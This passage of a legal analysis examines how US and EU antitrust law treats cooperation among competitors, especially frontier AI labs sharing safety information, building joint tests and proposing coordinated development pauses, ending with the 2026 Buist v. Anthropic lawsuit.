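Courts have also let similar private cases proceed. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a suit against Atlantic City hotels that used the same pricing platform. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that it was enough to allege that the hotels gave the platform current private data on prices and occupancy, knew their competitors did the same, and usually charged what it recommended.

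None of these cases involved joint research, but they are a warning to research partners who plan to hire a consultant to collect their costs, because using an intermediary does not make it safe to share sensitive data. The department objected that the shared data revealed the firms' strategic choices. Test results for a new cathode need not reveal such choices, but each partner's research budget and planned launch date would.

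### The 2026 inquiry

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public to help them write new guidance on collaborations between competitors. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026) lists the questions. The agencies asked which topics needed guidance, such as joint licensing, which new technologies and business models the guidance should cover, such as pricing algorithms and data sharing, and what had changed in law, economics and technology since 2000. Comments were due April 24.

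Ferguson, by then the FTC's chairman, criticized the withdrawal much more harshly than he had in 2024. In the FTC's announcement, he said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and had "left millions of businesses in the dark". Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Antitrust Division, said collaborations that help competition are "not only permissible but also encouraged". Both agencies said they were considering new guidance built on the 2000 guidelines, so the old safety zones may return in some form.

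Lawyers and business groups have asked mainly for more certainty. In *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026), the law firm Wiley encouraged companies to tell the agencies which parts of the old guidelines had been useful. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, wanted guidance on algorithmic pricing, information exchange and artificial intelligence, but warned in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* that overly detailed rules could discourage useful projects.

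The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, put the question to its own panel of antitrust experts, which includes former senior officials from seven administrations. It published their answers in July. Several called for the return of safe harbours. One wanted clear numerical limits to cite to clients. Another thought general standards would help even without a specified number of competitors or minimum age for data. A third wanted the agencies to revive the health care safety zone and update it for use in every industry. Others wanted to know when competitors may give private data to the same software company.

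Numerical limits are easier to apply, and experience since 1993 shows how widely firms will use them. But a single minimum age for data would suit few industries, as the difference between chicken and apartments shows. The agencies could tie the minimum age to the length of a typical contract, which firms could still apply without an economist. The research safety zone avoids this problem, but secret research poses the same difficulty for it as for the British test.

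The agencies had apparently not published new guidelines or a draft by early December 2026. Companies that want an answer sooner can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. In November, most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to a special exemption for safety cooperation among AI developers, and one stressed that replies should be prompt.

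## Safety cooperation among frontier AI labs and the antitrust worry

The companies that develop the most capable AI models have cooperated on safety since 2023, but they say antitrust law keeps them from doing more.

### What the labs have done together

Frontier AI labs cooperate on safety mostly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and that now includes Amazon and Meta. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director says it develops safety practices and has allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations.

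In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about the risks of their models. The Forum had spent about a year working out its scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers information about:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards)
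- threats, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

Sharing among Frontier Model Forum members is voluntary. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, a lab that receives a competitor's collection of jailbreaks may use it to strengthen its own safeguards, but not simply to make a more attractive product. This restriction makes cooperation on safety less likely to spill over into commercial matters.

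During the first year, members shared information about vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or harmful ends. It says the exchanges made members' models safer, but describes the improvements only in general terms.

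In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also worked together directly, each running its own internal safety tests on the other's models and publishing its findings. They tested only models that were already public, so the tests could not catch problems before release. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit. Commercial rivalry may also explain it, since few companies would willingly give an unreleased product to their closest competitor even if the law clearly allowed it.

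By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation (copying a model through its outputs) by Chinese competitors in violation of the labs' terms of service, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). That September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

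### What they hold back

Meserole told a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026, that antitrust law had made the Forum cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that its members had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

Frontier labs have a good reason to talk to each other. Someone who wants to copy a model through distillation can spread the work over many accounts at several companies, so no single lab sees the whole pattern. Meserole said that foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months and now trail by about four to six, and that distillation was probably part of the reason.

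The difference between identifying distillation and countering it makes legal sense. Descriptions of how suspicious accounts behave resemble descriptions of malicious software, which the agencies have long let competitors share. But to counter distillation, the labs might agree to refuse the same customers, limit how much any account can buy, or hold back their best models. Antitrust law expects each firm to make such decisions alone. The companies accused of distillation also sell competing models, so a joint campaign against them would protect the labs' sales as well as the public. If the labs shared a blacklist, one mistake could cut an innocent start-up off from every leading model.

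A lab faces much less antitrust risk if it receives a warning and decides for itself whether to block the account. The labs could also discuss purely technical defences, such as ways to make a model's outputs less useful for training, without promising anything about customers. The law therefore probably allows more than the Forum's members had tried by June. But they were unsure what they could lawfully share even about detection, according to a Bloomberg report that the International Center for Law & Economics cites in its comments to regulators.

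Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the fullest argument that antitrust law deters safety work. It reports that employees of leading developers often say, off the record, that their companies' lawyers are a central reason the companies do not cooperate more. Researchers who find a flaw may not bother to ask permission to warn another lab if the legal review would take weeks. Small companies have fewer lawyers and do not belong to the Forum, so they may find cooperation even harder.

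This evidence comes mostly from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article is by people who had drafted an earlier proposal for an exemption and advised the sponsors of a 2026 bill. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Meserole's testimony is stronger because he gave it under oath and named a specific conversation that had not taken place. Officials could give Congress no such example before the 1984 Act. But the Forum's members fund it, and his testimony does not show how much safer anyone would have been if the conversation had happened.

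### From low to high risk

Felstead lists several ways labs could cooperate and thinks most are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The table lists them roughly from least to most risky, assuming the labs involved have a large share of the market.

| Kind of cooperation | Main legal reason for its place | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's released models | Anyone can buy access, so neither lab learns a secret | Agreeing to hide bad results from customers |
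| Reporting vulnerabilities | Technical details reveal little about prices or plans | Describing unreleased products, or jointly blocking customers |
| Joint safety research | The 1984 Act guarantees the rule of reason for research contracts | Promising to do no separate research |
| Pooling computers for safety work | The Act covers shared facilities, but computing is a major cost for every lab | Sharing capacity plans, or limiting what each lab buys |
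| Testing each other's unreleased models | Each lab learns what the other will soon sell | Letting product managers see the results |
| Common safety standards | A standard can exclude a competitor or limit how good a product gets | Agreeing that nobody will sell a model that fails |

Reporting a vulnerability may have statutory protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers methods of getting past a security control, which arguably include jailbreaks. Felstead sees some merit in this argument but would prefer Congress to make the protection explicit, while Just Security says that the Act does not cover the current risks. A report that a model can help to design a virus is much harder to fit into a law about computer security. Such a report may also reveal how advanced a lab's research is, particularly if the model is unreleased.

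Sharing computing power can raise antitrust concerns. Suppose three labs set up a shared cluster of chips for safety experiments. If each lab tells the others when it will be too busy training its next model to use the cluster, they all learn roughly when that model will be released. An independent operator could handle the bookings and keep them confidential. But if the labs also agreed not to buy more chips of their own, they would limit how much AI each could develop and sell, and a court might treat that as an output restriction.

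Access to unreleased models creates a similar problem, because a competitor can learn about upcoming products from the tests. The labs could assign the testing to an outsider, or to a few employees with no role in product decisions, much as the four American pump makers did in their joint research. The testers should report only what the labs need to fix a danger, and leave out results such as a score for general programming ability, which would give a competitor far more information than it needs.

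Standards come last because they can affect firms that had no say in writing them. Large labs might agree on a safety test so expensive that only they could afford it, just as the steel companies used a fire code to keep out plastic conduit. They could also agree not to be safer than some minimum, as the German carmakers did with diesel exhaust. One of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that a standards body could deal with AI safety under current law. The 2004 extension would protect such a body only if it included outsiders, and the labs themselves would still face treble damages.

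Some agreements would be illegal per se even if the labs made them for safety reasons. Felstead's examples include two labs agreeing on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more safety research, and two labs dividing customers so that one serves businesses and the other serves consumers. Agreements to pause development carry much more antitrust risk than anything in the table.

In 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. It withheld the model from the public because attackers could have used it too. Madhavi Singh, writing for the University of Chicago's ProMarket site, argues that this consortium, Project Glasswing, could violate Section 1. Its members share information about security and can secure their products before excluded competitors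 can. Singh thinks a court could even treat it as a boycott, which can be illegal per se.

The boycott argument depends on who chose the members. If Anthropic decided alone who would get its model, Section 1 does not cover that decision, just as it does not cover a manufacturer's choice of dealers. If Google and the others had helped decide which of their competitors to leave out, the argument would be much stronger.

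### Three labs build a test

Suppose three labs with 30, 20 and 10 percent of the market for general-purpose AI models want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Each has its own test, but none is very good. The labs sign a contract to build a better one. They will pool their existing questions, hire biologists to write new ones and grade the answers, and try the test on released models. Each lab will then run the finished test on its own models.

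The labs should first check that the project counts as a joint venture under the 1984 Act. The Act's definition mentions the testing of "models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes". Building a test is research by any normal definition, so the labs do not need to rely on the word "models", which Congress did not write with AI in mind. Felstead also concludes that the Act probably covers joint work on methods for testing AI models.

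Next, the labs should remove anything that the Act excludes. They do not need to tell each other their prices, sales or release dates. They should not promise to give up their own tests, since that would do little to prevent misuse of the joint test. Above all, they should not agree on what to do with the results. A clause barring labs from releasing any model that scores above 70 would restrict what each lab sells, and the Act would not protect it. Without that clause, a lab whose model scores 75 decides for itself whether to release the model, delay it, or add safeguards.

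Courts then judge the contract under the rule of reason, and the labs can also file a notice to limit damages. In the notice, they could describe the project as research on how to measure whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. They would not have to publish the questions, which might be dangerous.

A plaintiff could still argue that the project harmed competition by replacing three tests with one, so that a mistake in the joint test would now mislead most of the industry. The labs could reply that universities, government institutes and independent testers do similar work, and that each lab remains free to do more. They should present evidence that the joint test is better or cheaper than any one of them could have built, and that customers want models that have passed a reliable test. Saying that the test might prevent a catastrophe would not be enough, because that is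 not a benefit to competition. With no clause on releases in their agreement, the labs would have a strong case.

### The same test in Europe

In the European Union, the first question is whether the labs' project restricts competition at all. It may not, because the labs still compete to sell models, they remain free to write their own tests, and the joint work does not reveal anyone's commercial plans. If the project does not restrict competition, Article 101(1) does not apply to the contract, and the labs do not need an exemption.

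If the labs still want the certainty of the block exemption, they must deal with its 25 percent limit on competitors' combined market share. They have 60 percent of the market for AI models, but the limit applies to the products that the research could improve or replace, and it is not obvious what those are. If the test improves the models, for instance because the labs use it to train safer ones, the project does not qualify. If the relevant product is testing services, and the labs neither sell these nor would soon do so, they do not count as competitors and the limit does not apply. The labs could also argue that the research is too early to be aimed at any particular product, but a cautious lawyer would not rely on either argument alone.

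The regulation's other conditions are easier to meet. Each lab must get full access to the finished test, including for further research. If the test works only with grading software that one lab developed earlier, that lab must let the others use the software, though it may charge a reasonable fee.

A clause banning the release of models that score above 70 would weaken the labs' legal protection more in Europe than in the United States. In the United States, the 1984 Act would still protect the rest of the project. Under the EU regulation, a limit on sales is a hardcore restriction, so the labs would lose the exemption for the whole contract. They would then have to show that it met all four conditions of Article 101(3), including that the restriction was indispensable. Indispensability would be hard to show if each lab could safely decide for itself what to release.

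In both places, the labs can probably build the test together if each decides for itself how to use it. They lose much of the legal protection if they agree on a rule that uses the test to determine what they sell.

### Do fast exchanges need a contract?

Just Security argues that the 1984 Act does not suit AI safety because researchers need to share information quickly and informally. It says that formal contracts will often be inappropriate, so the labs will generally be unable to file a notice.

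The Act's text partly supports this. Its definition of a joint venture is broad enough to include researchers who exchange test results. But Felstead points out that section 4302, which guarantees the rule of reason, applies only to "making or performing a contract". An engineer who telephones a friend at another lab about a new jailbreak is probably doing neither. Without a written agreement, the labs also have nothing to file a notice about.

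The engineer loses less than this suggests, because courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information anyway, and sharing a description of a jailbreak would be unlikely to fail it. The labs do lose the limit on damages, but that matters only if a plaintiff wins.

The labs can sign one agreement in advance that covers many exchanges, as the Forum's members did in March 2025, instead of signing a new contract for each one. If the agreement describes joint research, its members can file a notice for it. Under such an agreement, an engineer who finds a flaw can report it the same day if it belongs to one of the agreed categories.

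But the Forum took about a year to define those categories, and a framework agreement does not help with a danger nobody foresaw or a company that has not signed. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier labs, but SpaceXAI, for example, was not a member when the Just Security article appeared. The Act therefore works fairly well for regular exchanges among a known group of labs but poorly for an urgent warning to a lab outside the group.

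### How a worry about racing became a worry about antitrust

The argument for cooperation is older than the Forum. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if they cooperated but each believes it gains by not doing so. Suppose every lab would like to spend three more months testing its next model. A lab that does this alone may lose customers to one that does not, so none of them does it.

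In 2020 Brundage and many colleagues proposed more practical steps in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They suggested, for example, that developers share AI incident reports and methods for red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The following year *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*, by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, found that some proposals of this kind could conflict with competition law and suggested ways to reduce the conflict.

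By 2024 the labs were raising the issue themselves, and Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what safety cooperation the antitrust laws allow. In 2025 Felstead found that most such cooperation would probably be lawful, but that legal uncertainty could still deter it. A lab already under pressure to release its next model has little reason to accept even a small legal risk for a joint project. Felstead wanted Congress to amend the 1984 Act or create an exemption like the one for cyber threats, and wanted the antitrust agencies to issue new guidelines.

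Over these years the argument came to cover two problems. If the labs do not share a list of jailbreaks because their lawyers are nervous, clearer guidance could solve the problem, since the law probably already allows the sharing. If they cannot agree to spend three more months on testing, the law itself is the obstacle. Applied to a testing agreement, Askell and colleagues' argument is that competition makes the product dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in 1978, and the Court rejected it.

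### The case that the law already leaves room

Lawyers who doubt the need for a waiver can point out that six competing labs have shared information about vulnerabilities for more than a year, and that two of them have published tests of each other's models. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

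One such route is a business review letter. Just Security objects that the Justice Department often takes months to answer, which is too slow for an emergency. But Singh notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the department expedited several letters to companies supplying medicines and protective equipment. It could do the same for AI safety. The labs could also ask about a standing arrangement before they need it, as the electricity industry did in 2000.

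Some critics suspect that the labs are using antitrust law as an excuse. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". One of the Chamber's experts argued that the major developers had already shown they did not put safety first, and that the government should regulate them instead.

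This criticism has some force. A lab that wants to keep its best safety methods to itself for competitive advantage can blame its lawyers. But labs do have reason to fear lawsuits. Less than a week after Amodei's essay, subscribers sued four AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. The critics are most persuasive about broad exemptions, and have less to say about an engineer who cannot get permission to warn another lab about a jailbreak.

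### What officials have said

US officials have encouraged some cooperation without saying exactly what is allowed. In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security. The same month, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said his staff talked every day about information sharing and collaboration in AI. He was open to "creative solutions" but stressed that the division's main task was to stop unlawful collaboration. He would not comment on the labs' exchange of information about distillation (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

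Officials became more critical in the autumn, when the labs began to talk about slowing down. On September 15, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

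Lina Khan, who led the commission before Ferguson, under President Biden, was just as sceptical. In October she dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves, calling the industry's record of self-regulation "a proven failure" (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)).

None of these officials objected to labs sharing vulnerabilities or building tests together. The agencies could issue a short statement that they do not intend to challenge such work, like the one they issued on cyber threats in 2014. This would take little effort and would remove much of the labs' excuse for not cooperating. The agencies could include the statement in the guidelines they are considering, on which they accepted comments until May 21.

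## Agreements to slow or pause AI development

Three labs that build a safety test together are on fairly firm legal ground as long as each decides for itself what to do with the results. They could instead agree that if any of their models fails the test, all three will stop work on similar models until they understand the danger. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that such a pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

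### Why a slowdown differs from joint research

Labs that agree to pause AI development produce nothing together, unlike research partners, who combine their skills or money to produce something and accept limits on competition to make the project work. Each lab promises to do less than it would have done in competition with the others, so the agreement is an output restriction in form, whatever the reason for it. This would be true even if the labs kept selling existing models, because an agreement not to develop new products also restricts output.

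The 1984 Act would not help much, because it excludes promises to stop developing or selling models from its protection. A court would probably not treat such a promise as an ancillary restraint either, because the labs can build and run their test without promising to stop work when a model fails it.

Such promises are suspect under antitrust law partly because they can be very profitable. Suppose each of the three labs spends $5 billion to train a new model and releases two a year, because it would otherwise lose customers to the others. If all three agree to release one a year, each can keep its customers and prices and save $5 billion a year. A lab that slowed down alone would save the same amount but might lose much more in sales. Labs that care only about profit would therefore want the same agreement as labs that fear a catastrophe, and a court would have trouble telling the two kinds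 of lab apart, as the smog case showed.

Courts ordinarily condemn output restrictions under the per se rule. The Supreme Court said so in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), but it made an exception for the NCAA's limits on televised football games. It applied the rule of reason because college teams cannot play at all unless they agree on matters such as the size of the field, though it still ruled against the NCAA. AI labs would find it hard to use this exception, because they already sell models without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

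The labs would have a better chance arguing, as Felstead mentions, that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. No court has judged a safety pause among AI developers. If a judge accepted this argument, the labs would still have to show that their pause benefits competition.

### *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*

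The main obstacle at that point is a 1978 Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from quoting a price before a client had chosen an engineer. Clients were supposed to choose on reputation and then negotiate the fee. If that failed, they could turn to another engineer, but they could never compare several prices at once. The Justice Department sued in 1972.

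The society admitted that it had the rule and defended it on the grounds that competition on price "would be dangerous to the public health, safety, and welfare". It argued that most clients cannot judge how much design work a project needs, so an engineer who has to offer the lowest price will be tempted to do less of it, and the resulting building may be wasteful or may collapse.

The trial judge rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real, and the Supreme Court agreed that no such finding was needed. The rule kept every client from comparing prices, even on simple projects, so the Court could see that it harmed competition without studying the industry in detail. The society could then defend the rule only by showing that it helped competition in some way. It had argued instead that competition was bad for the public, which is not a defence under the rule of reason.

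The Court explained that Congress had already settled the matter in the Sherman Act, which rests on the judgment that competition leads to better goods as well as lower prices. That judgment may sometimes be wrong, but only Congress can make exceptions. On safety, the Court noted that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made. If the makers of every dangerous product could agree not to compete, the Act would have little effect.

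The decision left professions some freedom. The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition, and it said the society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Each engineer could still decide independently not to compete on price.

### Does catastrophic risk make AI different?

Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is a different kind of case, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause that depended on test results and had an outside monitor.

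Harm to outsiders matters because competition mainly improves what customers want and will pay for. A company that buys an AI model to write software has little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger make a virus. But engineering can also harm outsiders, since the people who drive across a bridge did not hire its designer. The Supreme Court knew that unsafe engineering endangers the public and still rejected the engineers' safety defence.

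The size of the harm is a more convincing difference. Engineers can expect to pay damages if their bridge collapses, which gives them a reason to be careful even when a client wants to save money. An AI company could not compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it much less. But the Court based its reasoning on who should decide when competition is too dangerous. A greater danger gives Congress a stronger reason to act, but it does not follow that the competing labs themselves should decide.

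A pause could also be much narrower than the engineers' rule, which applied to every project. If the labs paused work only after a model failed a test, and only on similar models, they would restrict competition less. That would help them under the rule of reason, but only if a court first accepted that the pause has a benefit it may consider.

The labs' best defense of a pause is probably to argue that customers want safety. A hospital may refuse to buy any AI model because it cannot tell which ones are dangerous. If a pause gave it confidence in the models that remained on sale, the labs would sell more, and a court could count that as a benefit to competition. But the labs could achieve much of that benefit by publishing the results of a common test and letting the hospital choose, and a plaintiff would argue that this alternative is less harmful to competition.

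In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its antitrust experts about an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. One replied that the 1978 decision arguably prevents courts and agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to do so. This expert warned that if they did it for AI, other industries would ask them to consider many other social and economic goals. Another expert thought the rule of reason could handle the legitimate cooperation needed now. The question remains open because no court has faced a danger on this scale, but a lab's lawyer would have to assume that the safety defence will fail.

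### Four ways to arrange a pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most developed proposal for a pause, *Coordinated Pausing*. Felstead summarizes its five steps:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and also stop work on similar models.
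4. The developers investigate the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organize this, which carry very different legal risks. Suppose labs A, B and C all test their models for the ability to help make biological weapons, and A's model fails.

| Arrangement | What B and C do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
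| Each lab acts alone | Decide for themselves whether to stop | Low |
| Each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor | Stop when the auditor tells them to | Considerable |
| The labs have a contract with one another | Stop because they promised A that they would | Very high |
| A law requires the pause | Stop because the law says so | None for obeying the law |

If each lab acts alone, Section 1 does not apply because there is no agreement, though the public may still press B and C to stop. That pressure may not work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to suspend their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, and none could be sure that the others would follow if it did.

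A lab that announces it will pause if its competitors do takes a legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC brought a case, later settled, against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts that had used a public call with stock analysts to tell its only competitor how they could end a price war. A public essay about AI safety is very different from an offer to raise coupon prices, but a lab's lawyers would still want to review it before publication.

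In a direct contract, the labs promise one another that they will hire a tester, report failures and stop work. Felstead considers this the riskiest arrangement, because a court could treat it as a naked output restriction and apply the per se rule.

With a shared auditor, each lab signs a separate contract, so A, B and C make no written promises to each other. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, particularly if the auditor is independent and applies an objective test with no room for discretion. But B and C still stop work when A's model fails, and courts have found agreements among competitors despite separate contracts. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one by one to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker had agreed on the understanding that its competitors would do the same, so the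 court treated the arrangement as also being an agreement among the makers. Labs that sign with an auditor only because their competitors are signing would have the same problem. They would be much safer if the auditor only published the results and each lab then decided for itself what to do.

Felstead notes that the terms that make a pause work are also a plaintiff's best evidence of an illegal agreement. A lab will stop only if it knows when the others must stop, can check that they have, and expects cheaters to be penalized. Checking compliance could also reveal when a lab's next model will be ready, unless an outside inspector reported only whether each lab had stopped.

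OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if it shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But Felstead points out that OpenAI would presumably need the other developer's consent to start helping, and the charter refers to case-by-case agreements. Carrying out the promise might therefore create an illegal agreement to restrict output.

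A pause required by law would avoid this antitrust risk, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. The government would have to impose the duty itself. In 1940, oil companies defended a scheme to raise gasoline prices partly by arguing that federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. A US state could also require a pause, but if it let the labs settle the terms among themselves, courts would expect state officials to supervise their agreement.

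### A pause under Article 101

A pause that covers every leading lab will usually have to satisfy European competition law as well. The European Commission would probably treat an agreed pause as a restriction by object, as it did the German carmakers' agreement on cleaning diesel exhaust.

The labs could still try to prove that they met the four conditions of Article 101(3), which the American per se rule would not allow. They might also find it easier to rely on safety. In the sustainability chapter of its 2023 guidelines, the Commission accepts some benefits to society as a whole if the product's buyers largely belong to the group that benefits. Nearly everyone who pays for an AI model would gain from avoiding a pandemic. But the Commission has not said whether AI safety belongs under sustainability, and the labs would need evidence that the pause reduces the danger and that no less restrictive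 measure would achieve this. They would also have to keep competing on price and on the quality of their existing models.

### Asking for a law together

Competitors may jointly ask the government to impose a pause, even if antitrust law bars them from agreeing to one themselves. This protection comes from a 1961 Supreme Court decision in a dispute between railroads and truckers. The railroads had paid for a publicity campaign against long-distance trucking, partly through groups that seemed independent, and had helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The truckers sued under the Sherman Act and lost, even though the railroads had wanted to damage them as competitors.

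The Court reasoned that a government needs to hear what people want, and that Congress wrote the Sherman Act to regulate business rather than politics. It also would not assume that Congress meant to interfere with the constitutional right to petition the government. In 1965 the Court applied the same rule to companies that lobby executive officials. The rule does not protect a sham, such as a series of baseless legal objections that a company files only to delay a competitor.

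Law360 reported in October 2026 that the AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together. The rule protected that request, and it would also protect a joint request for a law that suspends all large training runs for six months.

Competing AI labs may not jointly suspend training runs to win a law slowing or pausing AI development. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a boycott by defence lawyers who wanted the city to change its pay rates. The lawyers were free to campaign for the change, but their boycott was an agreement among competitors to withhold services, and its political aim did not protect it. Similarly, if labs meet to draft a letter to Congress and also compare release dates, antitrust law still applies to their discussion of release dates.

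### From Anthropic's June essay to the September statements

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. According to Felstead, Anthropic said AI had not reached that point but was speeding up its own development at an alarming rate. Small flaws in today's models might grow worse as those models build the next ones.

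Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead, and that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic planned to spend the following months discussing such options with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies.

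The essay's offer was conditional and had no date, so it did not commit anyone to a pause. But Felstead observed that a market leader had now publicly offered to stop developing its most profitable products if its competitors did the same. He thought Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against carrying out the offer.

On September 12 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay in which he asked for an antitrust waiver and called for the industry to cooperate to slow the development of new capabilities. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei also wrote that the government should mediate discussions between the labs "or at least enable" them. Mediation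 by officials would not protect the labs any more than informal approval protected the oil companies, so a waiver would have to come from someone with the power to grant it.

Two days later, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the talks with Anthropic and Google.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for Northern California. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States.

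The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to. Subscribers who pay the same monthly price would then get less for their money. In antitrust terms, the plaintiffs treat the speed of improvement as a kind of output.

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026), the plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They do not object to a company that slows down alone for safety reasons, and they accept that the companies may lobby for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. They agree with the labs that AI may be dangerous, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that it could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

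Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the plaintiffs do not claim the companies' fears are fake. They do not need to, because under the 1978 decision an agreement to suppress competition is illegal even if its members sincerely believe that competition is dangerous.

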